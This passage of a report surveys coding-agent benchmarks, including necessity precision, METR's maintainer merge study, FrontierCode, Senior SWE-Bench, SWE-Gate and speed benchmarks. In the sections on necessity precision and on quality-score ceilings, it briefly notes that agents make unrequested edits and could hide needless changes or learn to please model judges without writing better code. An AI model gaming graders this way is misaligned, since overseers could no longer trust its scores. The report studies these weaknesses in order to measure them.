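*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs in working programs, but measures precision, the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. It allows a line or two of slack per bug, so a slightly longer fix does not lower the score. On a set of 484 programs with larger bugs, some in full repositories, models rank differently by precision than by tests passed. GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84% against 76%), but its precision was lower (61% against 78%). Even Claude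 Code, which could run the tests, had a precision of only about 50% on a sample of the single-line bugs.

About 2% of the imprecise patches that the researchers inspected had lost points for fixing bugs that the reference solution had missed.

How much a model edits may also depend on who wrote the original code. In *CROCODIL* (2026), four open-weight models edited their own code up to 14% less than code written by other models. Some over-editing may therefore come from models rewriting unfamiliar code in their own style.

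### Testing each piece of a patch

Real issues rarely come with a known minimal fix. Goel and colleagues avoid the need for one with a method called Delta Residue Attribution, which removes each piece of a patch in turn to see whether the tests still pass:

1. Replay the agent's edits and record which step last changed each line.
2. Split the final patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, or a whole file if the agent created or deleted it.
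3. Undo one unit, leave the others in place, and rerun the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.
4. Mark the unit as needed if any test fails and as unneeded if they all pass. Then restore it and go on to the next.

Write $n(u) = 1$ if unit *u* is needed and 0 if it is not. The necessity precision of a patch with the set of units *U* is the needed units divided by all units:

$$\mathrm{NP} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} n(u).$$

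Take the invented blogging program again, in which duplicate tags appear under a post. Suppose an agent's patch has five units in different parts of the code:

| Unit | Change | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a function `unique`, which removes duplicates and sorts the tags | Fail | Needed |
| 2 | Imports `unique` into the file with `show_tags` | Fail | Needed |
| 3 | Calls `unique` in `show_tags` | Fail | Needed |
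| 4 | Stops the page from crashing when a post has no tags | Pass | Unneeded |
| 5 | Renames a variable in another function | Pass | Unneeded |

The necessity precision is 3/5, or 0.6. Unit 4 counts as unneeded only because no test contains a post without tags.

A patch with a single unit always scores 1, because undoing it brings the bug back. An agent could therefore hide a needless change by writing it right next to the fix. Undoing units one at a time can also mislead. If the agent adds a pointless logging function and a call to it, undoing only the function crashes the program, so the function counts as needed. If two units each fix the bug on their own, both count as unneeded.

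Grading on Verified restores the project's test files, so it cannot show whether an agent's edits to tests are needed. Goel and colleagues therefore report necessity mainly for code units, leaving out tests, documentation, configuration and formatting.

### Findings from 7,660 patches

The study applied the method to 7,660 passing patches from 18 models, 6,728 on Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, and graded the developers' patches the same way. On Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone.

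Most of the apparent excess arises because the reference patch leaves out the developer's tests, while the agent's patch includes its own. On Verified, 61% of the agents' extra edits (unneeded units plus all edits to tests) were to tests, 21% to code and 13% to documentation. On DeepSWE, where the tasks involve building features, 58% were to code.

Many reviewers would welcome the tests that agents add. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the benchmark's own tests caught 77%. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A score that penalised every extra line would discourage agents from writing such tests.

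The next table gives the average necessity precision for code:

| Benchmark and models | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, 18 models | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| DeepSWE, 17 models | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.609 | 0.499 |
| Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.597 | 0.481 |

On Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers. Three models, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. The averages are high partly because half of the developers' patches have one code unit and score 1 automatically. Among patches with several units, developers averaged 0.73 and agents about 0.75.

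A model's necessity precision barely correlates with how many Verified tasks it solves (the rank correlation is −0.10). Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code units per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. Necessity precision can therefore distinguish models with similar resolve rates. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (the same correlation is −0.59). This may be because stronger models add more behaviour that the tests do not check, but the study does not establish the cause.

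Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while writing the fix. Hardly any was left over from debugging, so cleaning up after experiments would not remove much.

### A stricter check reverses the result

Goel and colleagues then examined what the unneeded code does. For each unneeded unit, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short programs that call the changed code with various inputs. The researchers ran them on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the unit, and on the developer's patch. Of the 3,559 units they could check, 89% changed the program's behaviour:

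| Result for an unneeded agent unit | Share |
|---|---|
| The developer's patch behaves like the agent's patch with the unit | 35.5% |
| The developer's patch behaves like the agent's patch without the unit | 44.6% |
| The evidence is mixed, or the developer's patch matches neither | 8.5% |
| Removing the unit makes no observed difference | 11.5% |

The first row covers units where the agent and the developer made the same change in behaviour but no test checks for it. The stricter check counts these units as needed, which raises the agents' average on Verified from 0.887 to 0.925 and the developers' from 0.864 to 0.970. The agents go from 2.3 points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind.

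This comparison favours the developers, because their patch is the standard for useful behaviour. A guard that no test covers counts as needed if the developer added it, but an equally sensible guard that the agent added and the developer did not think of counts as unneeded. When the researchers counted every change in behaviour as needed, the agents were slightly ahead again, at 0.978 to 0.970. The safest reading is that agents and developers write similar amounts of code that does nothing, while agents make more changes that nobody asked for. The data do not show how many of those changes are improvements.

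Goel and colleagues have not yet collected human judgments, which would help. As a substitute, they checked whether unneeded units fall outside the functions that the developer changed, and only 43% do. Whether a unit is unneeded predicts where a developer would have left the code alone better than its size does, but this is far from proof that a reviewer would remove the rest.

### Removing the unneeded code

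An agent cannot run the benchmark's hidden tests, so Goel and colleagues tried three ways of trimming patches without them. In the self-audit, a model reviewed the finished patch and dropped any change it could not justify. In pruning, a program undid each unit of the patch and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. The simplest method stopped the agent as soon as its own tests passed.

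| Method | Removed units that were unneeded | Unneeded units found | Necessity precision | Patches still passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 0.924 → 0.944 | 98.2% |
| Pruning | 46.3% | 67.3% | 0.936 → 0.975 | 89.1% |
| Stopping early | – | – | 0.700 → 0.710 | 97.3% |

The first two columns use the stricter check. Each method covers a different set of patches, so the starting values differ.

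Pruning gives the highest necessity precision, but more than half of the units it removed were needed. The 89.1% figure also understates the risk of breaking a patch, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches in the pruning experiment have a single code unit, which the program never removes. Nearly all of the roughly 270 broken patches must therefore be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change.

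The self-audit is better for everyday use, since deleting an unneeded line is easier for a reviewer than noticing a missing one. The audit still leaves about two thirds of the unneeded code.

Rewriting a patch may work better than deleting parts of it. Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to shorten long patches and applied it to the output of four systems. The average patch went from 242% larger than the developer's to 4% larger, and the number of solved tasks changed by between −4 and +24 per system. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the same patches, each system lost 29 to 44 solved tasks. However, they judged correctness by Verified's own tests, so removing a guard that those tests don't cover would not have lowered the number of solved tasks.

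### Room above the developer

Developers' patches do not get full marks for necessity. Their average on Verified is 0.864, so the room above the human fix is

$$H = 1 - 0.864 = 0.136.$$

Some models already score higher than the developers. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, averages 0.946, about 0.06 above them on the same tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' training experiments, 8.5% of the correct repairs of unfamiliar kinds of bug changed fewer tokens than the reference repair, which researchers had built to be minimal.

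Most of this room for smaller changes is probably not worth using. Of the developers' code units that the tests don't need, 84% change what the program does. A developer wrote that code and a maintainer merged it, presumably for a reason. Under the stricter check, the room shrinks from 0.136 to 0.030. The room looks very large on Pro because the tests need only about half of the developers' code, more likely because the tests cover little of a large change than because the developers wrote unnecessary code.

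Necessity precision also has a maximum of 1, so it can saturate as the resolve rate did.

### Minimality against robustness

If the tests are weak, an agent can raise its necessity precision by making its code less robust. In the five-unit example, deleting the guard for posts without tags raises the score from 3/5 to 3/4 but makes the page crash again.

Scores based on patch length have the same fault. In django-10973, leaving out the password conversion makes a patch shorter, other things being equal, so a score that favors small edits would have rewarded the 25 patches that made this mistake.

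The two aims are likely to conflict often, because extra checks are a common form of over-editing but can also be what a repair needs to pass a stronger test suite. Among the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess in Zhu and colleagues' study, 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. Some of these additions were clearly out of proportion to the task. For example, to fix a condition that wrongly rejected some numeric data, GPT-5.5 added code to parse JSON, handle several other types of input and relabel a plot.

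### Combining the two

A score that rewards small edits must also require that the patch works, because otherwise an empty patch would always score best. Occasionally, though, an empty patch is the right answer. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) measures how often agents leave the code alone, which is correct only when the issue is already fixed. Necessity precision cannot be computed for an empty patch, because the patch has no units.

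Zhu and colleagues combined the two aims in a reward for training a small model. A failed repair received −0.2, and a passing one received 0.1 minus its excess. On unfamiliar kinds of bug, the trained model passed 78% of the time with an excess of 0.050, compared with 74% and 0.189 when the reward depended only on passing. But a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 receives less than a failed one. That may be acceptable when training on one-token bugs, but in a benchmark it would rank a long working patch below a broken one.

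A benchmark could avoid this by making the penalty small and applying it only to patches that pass. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the score of patch *p* on task *i* would be

$$q_i(p) = s_i(p)\,\bigl[1 - \lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{NP}_i(p))\bigr].$$

Suppose agent A solves 90% of the tasks with an average necessity precision of 0.80 on the solved tasks, and agent B solves 88% with 0.95:

| Weight λ | Agent A | Agent B |
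|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.2 | 86.4% | 87.1% |

The winner depends on λ, and nothing in the data determines what λ should be. Goel and colleagues recommend publishing necessity precision beside the resolve rate, with the developers' figure for comparison. That seems better than a combined score, because readers can decide for themselves how much a needless change matters.

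Builders should also measure necessity with the strongest tests available, such as the extended suites that reject wrong patches. If one of those tests loads a post without tags, the guard in the example becomes necessary and the score rises to 4/5. Minimality and robustness then conflict only over behaviour that no test covers. Better tests would also make more of the developers' code count as necessary, leaving agents much less room to score above the human fix.

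Whether an unrequested change is welcome depends on what the project's maintainers want, which even a strong test suite cannot measure. Some newer benchmarks therefore include more direct checks. FrontierCode includes limits on a patch's scope, and Senior SWE-Bench includes a check for bloat.

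## Review by maintainers and scores for code quality

A patch is mergeable if the project's maintainers would accept it into the code base. It has to work, but maintainers also look at whether other developers can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it will make later changes harder. SWE-bench's tests cover almost none of these other qualities. In the invented blogging program, an agent might write a 40-line routine to remove duplicate tags when the project already has a function for it. The patch would pass every test, but a maintainer would probably send it back for changes.

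Maintainers can turn down the human fix too, so on this criterion the reference patch does not automatically get full marks.

### METR's maintainer study

In its March 2026 study, METR had four active maintainers review patches for 95 Verified issues as they would ordinary pull requests. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 47 reference patches and 296 patches from agents, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only to estimate how often the tests reject a valid patch.

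The agents' patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from people. It removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for each rejection.

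The average merge rate, which counts every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, was 34.9 percentage points below the average test score. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, all of which their projects had already merged. METR therefore divides each merge rate by 0.68 to express it as a share of the human result. If maintainers would merge an agent's patches on 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. METR leaves the test scores unchanged because every reference patch passes the tests. After this adjustment, the average gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

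The averages behind the two gaps follow from simple algebra. If *t* is the average test score and *m* the average merge rate, then

$$t - m = 34.9 \quad\text{and}\quad t - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

so *m* is about 23% and *t* about 58%. The maintainers would merge about 39% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the developers'. METR's summary puts the share of passing patches that maintainers would not merge, even after the adjustment, at roughly half. By this calculation it is about 42%.

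The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and 30 at the high end, so merge rates would still be well below test scores.

### What the 68% means

Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of mergeable patches only if every reference patch deserves to be merged and the maintainers never accept a patch that does not. Suppose they wrongly accept a share *w* of the unmergeable patches. An agent whose true share of mergeable patches is *x* then has an observed merge rate of

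$$m = 0.68\,x + w\,(1 - x).$$

If *m* is 23% and *w* is 10%, *x* is about 22%, well below the adjusted figure of 33%. The adjustment may therefore overstate the agents' performance.

Some of the rejected reference patches may also fall short of the projects' current standards, since the issues are old and standards change. On average, the maintainers judged the reference patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable. They put at least half of the rejected ones at 80% or higher, so many of the rejections were probably over minor details on which reviewers differ.

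In terms of the earlier formula, the room above the human fix is

$$H = 100 - 68 = 32 \text{ points}.$$

An agent could beat the human developers on this measure. If maintainers accepted 80% of its patches, its adjusted score would be 118%. It is less clear how much of the 32-point gap between the developers' acceptance rate and 100% any agent could close. If reviewers reject some good patches more or less at random, they would not accept even flawless code every time.

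### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers sorted the patches they rejected into those that did not fix the issue, those that broke other code, and those with poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. Each group included patches that had passed the tests.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude Opus 4 produced only slightly more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly by writing higher-quality code. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

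METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes when measured by the tests and about 8 minutes when measured by the maintainers' decisions. Verified has few long tasks, so both figures are rough, but the ratio between them is large. The evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing is much weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference is not significant at the 5% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points when only the record-setting models are counted.

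The agents had a harder job than the developers because they got a single attempt, whereas developers usually revise a pull request after a reviewer comments on it. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, and some may have recognised the human patches, which would have raised the 68%. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the merge rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

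### FrontierCode

Hiring maintainers to read every patch from every new agent would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, maintainers write down their requirements once, so that programs and language models can check any patch against them. Cognition, which built FrontierCode, sells the coding agent Devin.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, released in June 2026. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for the projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each one. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the agent also gets the project's guidelines for testing and style. The grader checks several things:

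| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the patch |
| The project still builds and meets its style rules | The project's own commands |
| The agent's tests are meaningful | They must fail on the original code |
| The patch stays within scope | Limits on which files and how many lines it changes, sometimes with a model's review |
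| The code is readable and well designed | A language model reviews it against written criteria |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would not merge a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as a minor point of style. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

Adapting the tests to the agent's code addresses a common cause of wrong rejections. In pylint-4551, for example, FrontierCode's tool would replace `get_annotation` in the tests with the name the agent chose before running them. The tool can also alter the agent's code to fit the tests, so it might accidentally repair a real fault.

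Before release, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a lazy or incorrect solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the valid solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. This is a better safeguard than checking only that the reference passes, although a second solution by the same author may not differ from the reference in the ways an agent's would.

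One task shows how strict a blocker can be. A C++ project prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to replace them all with calls to a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. For a warning of two lines, the maintainer requires something like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
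              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `std::cerr` is standard error. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will send half of each message to the file and the other half to the screen. No test of current behaviour could catch this. A reviewer would be sensible to point it out, but it is debatable whether the whole patch should score 0 for a problem that the developer would fix in a few minutes in an ordinary review.

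### FrontierCode's scores

Lu and colleagues report results for all 150 tasks (Extended), the hardest 100 (Main) and the hardest 50 (Diamond):

| Model, June 2026 | Diamond | Main | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7% | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

The sets are nested, so subtraction gives the scores on the easier tasks. Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, where Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, scored about 79%. A third of the benchmark therefore had little headroom at release.

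By October, the best score on version 1.1 was 54.6%, and eight leading models were within 11 points of one another. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1 that month with larger tasks from 55% more repositories. The tasks also have 43% more blockers and emphasize thoroughness. For example, if the same bug exists in two places and the task description mentions only one, the agent should fix both.

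| Model, October 2026 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

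The same models' scores span 28 points on the new version. Some of that spread comes from the number of blockers, which has an effect like that of the chained tasks in Multi-step SWE. More blockers lower every agent's score, but weaker agents lose a larger share of theirs. If a patch has an independent 95% chance of meeting each blocker, it meets all of them 60% of the time when there are ten and 49% of the time when there are 14. With a 90% chance per blocker, the rate falls from 35% to 23%.

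### Senior SWE-Bench

*Senior SWE-Bench* reports correctness and quality as separate rates, which makes it easier to see what the quality checks add. Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, built it with researchers at Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from pull requests by experienced contributors to 12 repositories. The instructions read like chat messages from a colleague. In one task, the agent has to find out why a database's replication lag keeps growing until someone restarts the system.

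A patch has to get through six gates. The first two make up the basic solve rate, and the tasteful solve rate requires all six:

1. **Verifiers.** The patch passes tests that experts wrote in advance.
2. **Validation.** It passes tests that an AI agent writes for this particular patch.
3. **Rubric.** It scores above 0.5 on criteria specific to the task.
4. **Bloat.** It stays under a limit of 2×, presumably twice the size of the reference solution.
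5. **Practice.** It scores above 2 out of 5 for following the conventions of the code base.
6. **Relative taste.** It scores above 2 out of 5 for quality when judged against the reference.

The validation gate allows the instructions to be vague. In one task, the agent must extend Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations, to handle tasks with several steps. The original developer had Harbor look for a folder named `steps`, but `phases` would also have worked. A fixed test would have to require one name. In Senior SWE-Bench, an expert writes a recipe for what to test, such as whether the steps run in order, and the validation agent turns it into a script that uses the names in the patch. A second model reviews the script before it runs. Snorkel AI accepts a task only if, in three runs each, the reference solution always passes this process and an empty patch always fails.

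The latest leaderboard has 23 models. Here are six of them:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful share of basic solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scores ten points lower than Claude Opus 4.7 on the basic measure but nine points higher on the tasteful one. The quality gates therefore measure something that the correctness tests do not. They cannot reliably rank the leading models, because a score of 39% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points.

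About half the tasks had a tasteful solve rate of zero in July 2026. To check whether some of them were impossible, Snorkel AI gave agents a version of each task with extra hints, and the agents solved all but about five. Most very difficult benchmarks have weaker evidence that their hard tasks are sound.

Scores from different dates are not comparable. Shortly after the launch, the Snorkel AI leaderboard had Claude Opus 4.8 in first place at 24.0% and GPT-5.5 at 16.0%. The latest leaderboard lists them at 30.5% and 29.5%. Snorkel AI does not explain the change there, which could come from new runs, revised tasks or different grading. Because GPT-5.5 gained 13.5 points without becoming a better model, the rise in the top score from 24.0% to 39.3% overstates the progress. On the latest leaderboard, the top model, Opus 5.5, leads Opus 4.8 by 8.8 points.

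### Turning review comments into tests

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang et al., 2026) avoids model judges in the final grading by testing requirements that reviewers raised in real pull requests. In one pull request, a contributor to the Python library Pydantic added a feature by changing a public interface. A reviewer objected that this would break other people's code and suggested an extra parameter, which the contributor adopted. Both designs provide the feature, but a second test can check that code written for the old interface still works.

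To build a task, a language model extracts such a requirement from the review comments. An AI agent then finds a suitable place for it in a different repository, plants a bug there and writes two sets of tests, one for the bug and one for the requirement. Each task also includes two repairs. One passes only the bug tests, which proves that the bug can be fixed without meeting the requirement, and the other, the reference repair, passes both sets. The September 2026 benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python repositories.

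| Model | Fixes the bug | Also meets the requirement | Same, without being told the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 52.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.7% | 42.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 39.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Across the four models, 644 patches fixed the bug, but 221 of them (34%) broke the requirement even though the agents had read it. Those failures are hard to blame on over-strict tests. The last column differs because the agents were not told the requirement. In one task, a data library should raise an error for unsupported data types, and the hidden requirement is that the error message names the type. An agent that was never told this fails for the same reason as an agent that did not guess `get_annotation`.

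The comparison is also relevant to METR's single-attempt limit. Among GPT-5.5's patches that fixed the bug, the share that met the requirement rose from 55% to 70% when the agent was told about it. A reviewer's comment would presumably help at least as much. However, GPT-5.4 mini fixed the bug in fewer tasks when told about the requirement, 61.7% compared with 71.6%. He and colleagues ran each model only once per condition, so some of that drop may be chance.

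Only some review comments can become tests. SWE-Gate (He et al.) discards vague comments and those about naming, formatting or documentation. The remaining comments are mostly about error handling, data types and compatibility. SWE-Gate can therefore test whether a patch keeps an old interface working, but not whether the code is easy to maintain.

### Grading work by hand

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a person's. The October round had 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

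In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two named in the title top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. They are roughly tied on the index, but when graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six reached the standard for Epoch AI's employees on any task.

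Most of this work is not coding, so the result does not show which model writes better patches. It does suggest that models can tie on automatically graded benchmarks and still differ greatly in how useful their work is. If the November round was about as small as October's, one or two tasks could account for a good part of the 17 points.

### How far to trust the reviewers

Every score in this section depends on someone's judgement of quality, and people disagree. METR had two maintainers for scikit-learn but gave each of the project's patches to only one of them, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers agree. The closest substitute is the 68% for human patches, which compares the judgements of today's maintainers with those of the people who merged the patches years ago.

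Standards may also differ between projects. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is too large to be chance, but pytest had a single reviewer, who may be stricter than other pytest maintainers. Having several maintainers review the same patches would separate the two explanations.

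FrontierCode at least applies the same fixed criteria to all agents, but this does not remove the subjectivity, because one maintainer decides which criteria are blockers and how much the others weigh. Another maintainer of the same C++ project might have made the `LOG_WARNING()` rule a non-blocker, and Opus 4.8's patches would then have kept most of their points.

Language models are cheaper judges than maintainers, but they have biases too. As an earlier section described, model judges were more likely to approve failed patches from stronger agents. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Senior SWE-Bench averages the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and models from the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, hold the top nine places for tasteful solves. Gemini 4 Argon ranks fifth on the basic measure and tenth on the tasteful one.

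A bias towards familiar code would produce this result, but Gemini's code may actually be worse. Three smaller Gemini models also scored worse on necessity precision, which relies on tests rather than a model's opinion. Snorkel AI also sets the thresholds low and has calibrated them against human reviewers, so the judges only need to recognise poor code. Adding a Google model to the panel of judges, or having people regrade a sample without knowing which model wrote the code, would test for bias directly.

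Outsiders can check some of these benchmarks better than others. He et al. have published SWE-Gate's code and data, and Snorkel AI has published half of its tasks. Cognition keeps all of FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent contamination. That is reasonable given how many Verified fixes models have memorised, but nobody outside Cognition can look for bad criteria the way OpenAI's engineers did with Pro. Epoch AI, which reviews other organisations' benchmarks, gives the verdict "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

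The privacy matters more because Cognition sells a coding agent and Snorkel AI sells evaluation services, so both gain if people believe that older benchmarks no longer work. Lu and colleagues advertise an 81% improvement over Pro, but describe it in one place as a lower rate of wrongly accepted patches and in another as fewer grading errors of every kind. Readers cannot rerun the analysis to see which is right. Cognition also builds Devin partly on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) presents Cognition as a satisfied customer. There is no sign that this relationship affected the scores, and Anthropic's models also lead Senior SWE-Bench, which Cognition does not help grade.

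### The ceiling on a quality score

Quality scores can also saturate. Cognition replaced FrontierCode after less than five months, when the leading models had clustered around half the maximum score. Developers can also train models to satisfy a rubric that is published or that they can guess. An agent could learn to earn high scores from a model judge without writing code that people find easier to maintain.

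These benchmarks also restore the limit that METR's study had removed. SWE-Gate requires its reference repair to pass every check, so no patch can score higher. Senior SWE-Bench converts each quality score to a pass or fail, so a patch that is much better than the expert's gets the same credit as one that just clears the threshold. FrontierCode includes four solutions to each task, written by people to earn scores from 0 to 100%, so a person's solution again marks the top of the scale.

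That person's solution is often better than the one the project merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition uses a reference that differs from the original pull request, often because its reviews found subtle errors in the original. In one case an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Many of the original fixes would presumably lose points under FrontierCode's criteria. Grading them alongside the agents' patches would show how far the original developers fall below the maximum score, and whether any agent already scores higher than they do.

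## Scores with no fixed top: speed and competition

SPEC, a family of benchmarks for computer processors, measures how quickly a machine runs a fixed set of programs. When a participant in the April 2026 Hacker News discussion of SWE-bench compared it to SPEC, another replied that a speed benchmark doesn't saturate in this way, because people can always conceive of a faster processor. Halving the running time doubles the score, whatever the previous record was.

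A coding benchmark can work the same way if it measures a program's speed or its record against opponents. The developer's solution then gets a score like any other, and an agent can beat it. Press named two such benchmarks, AlgoTune and CodeClash, as part of the next stage after SWE-bench.

### Faster than the developer

Suppose a program takes 12 seconds to run. A developer's patch cuts this to 4 seconds, a threefold speedup. Agent A gets it down to 3 seconds and agent B to 1 second, and all three patches keep the program correct. Three benchmarks would score them differently:

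| Score | Developer | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speedup | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Speedup divided by the developer's (SWE-fficiency) | 1 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Share of running time removed (SWE-Perf) | 67% | 75% | 92% |
| At least 95% of the developer's speed (GSO) | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The plain speedup and SWE-fficiency's ratio have no maximum. SWE-Perf's score cannot exceed 100% because running time cannot fall below zero, but the developer's patch scores well below that maximum. GSO has the same ceiling as SWE-bench because the developer's patch always passes.

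### Building and timing the tasks

AlgoTune is the simplest of these benchmarks. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, describe it as 154 function-level tasks, in which the agent rewrites a piece of numerical code but not the libraries that the code uses. The other three use whole repositories and, like SWE-bench, start from changes that developers really made:

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
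|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| The agent gets | The code and one speed test | The code and a list of functions to speed up | The code and a slow script |
| The grader times | Speed tests written by a language model | The project's own unit tests | The same slow script, written by hand |
| Check for correctness | Outputs must match the original program's | The timed unit tests must pass | The project's existing tests must pass |

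For *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a language model search repositories for changes that looked like optimisations and write tests to time them. They kept the changes that made several tests much faster, then reviewed these by hand. About 60% of the tasks require changing code in languages other than Python, such as C.

A GSO task can have several tests, so the grader needs an average. Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean, which punishes slowdowns heavily. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the more common geometric mean is 10, which looks like a great success. The harmonic mean is

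$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{0.1}} \approx 0.2,$$

which counts as a fivefold slowdown.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Perf*, ran projects' unit tests before and after thousands of pull requests and looked for tests that had become faster. To avoid rewarding luck, they ran each test 20 times on the old code and 20 times on the new. They then shortened the old code's times in steps of 1%. The patch's score is the largest cut that still leaves the new code significantly faster.

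Ma and colleagues argue that unit tests are a poor measure of speed because developers design them to run quickly. According to OpenHands (2026), the SWE-fficiency team instead spent nearly 200 hours writing scripts that show the speedup from each developer's change. They also chose only pull requests that did not change the tests, so that no task would combine an optimisation with a new feature.

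### Where agents have beaten the developer

Agents' overall scores on all three benchmarks are still below the developers':

| Benchmark | Best agent result | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 41.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| SWE-Perf | 2.26%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.85% |
| SWE-fficiency | 0.225, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 |

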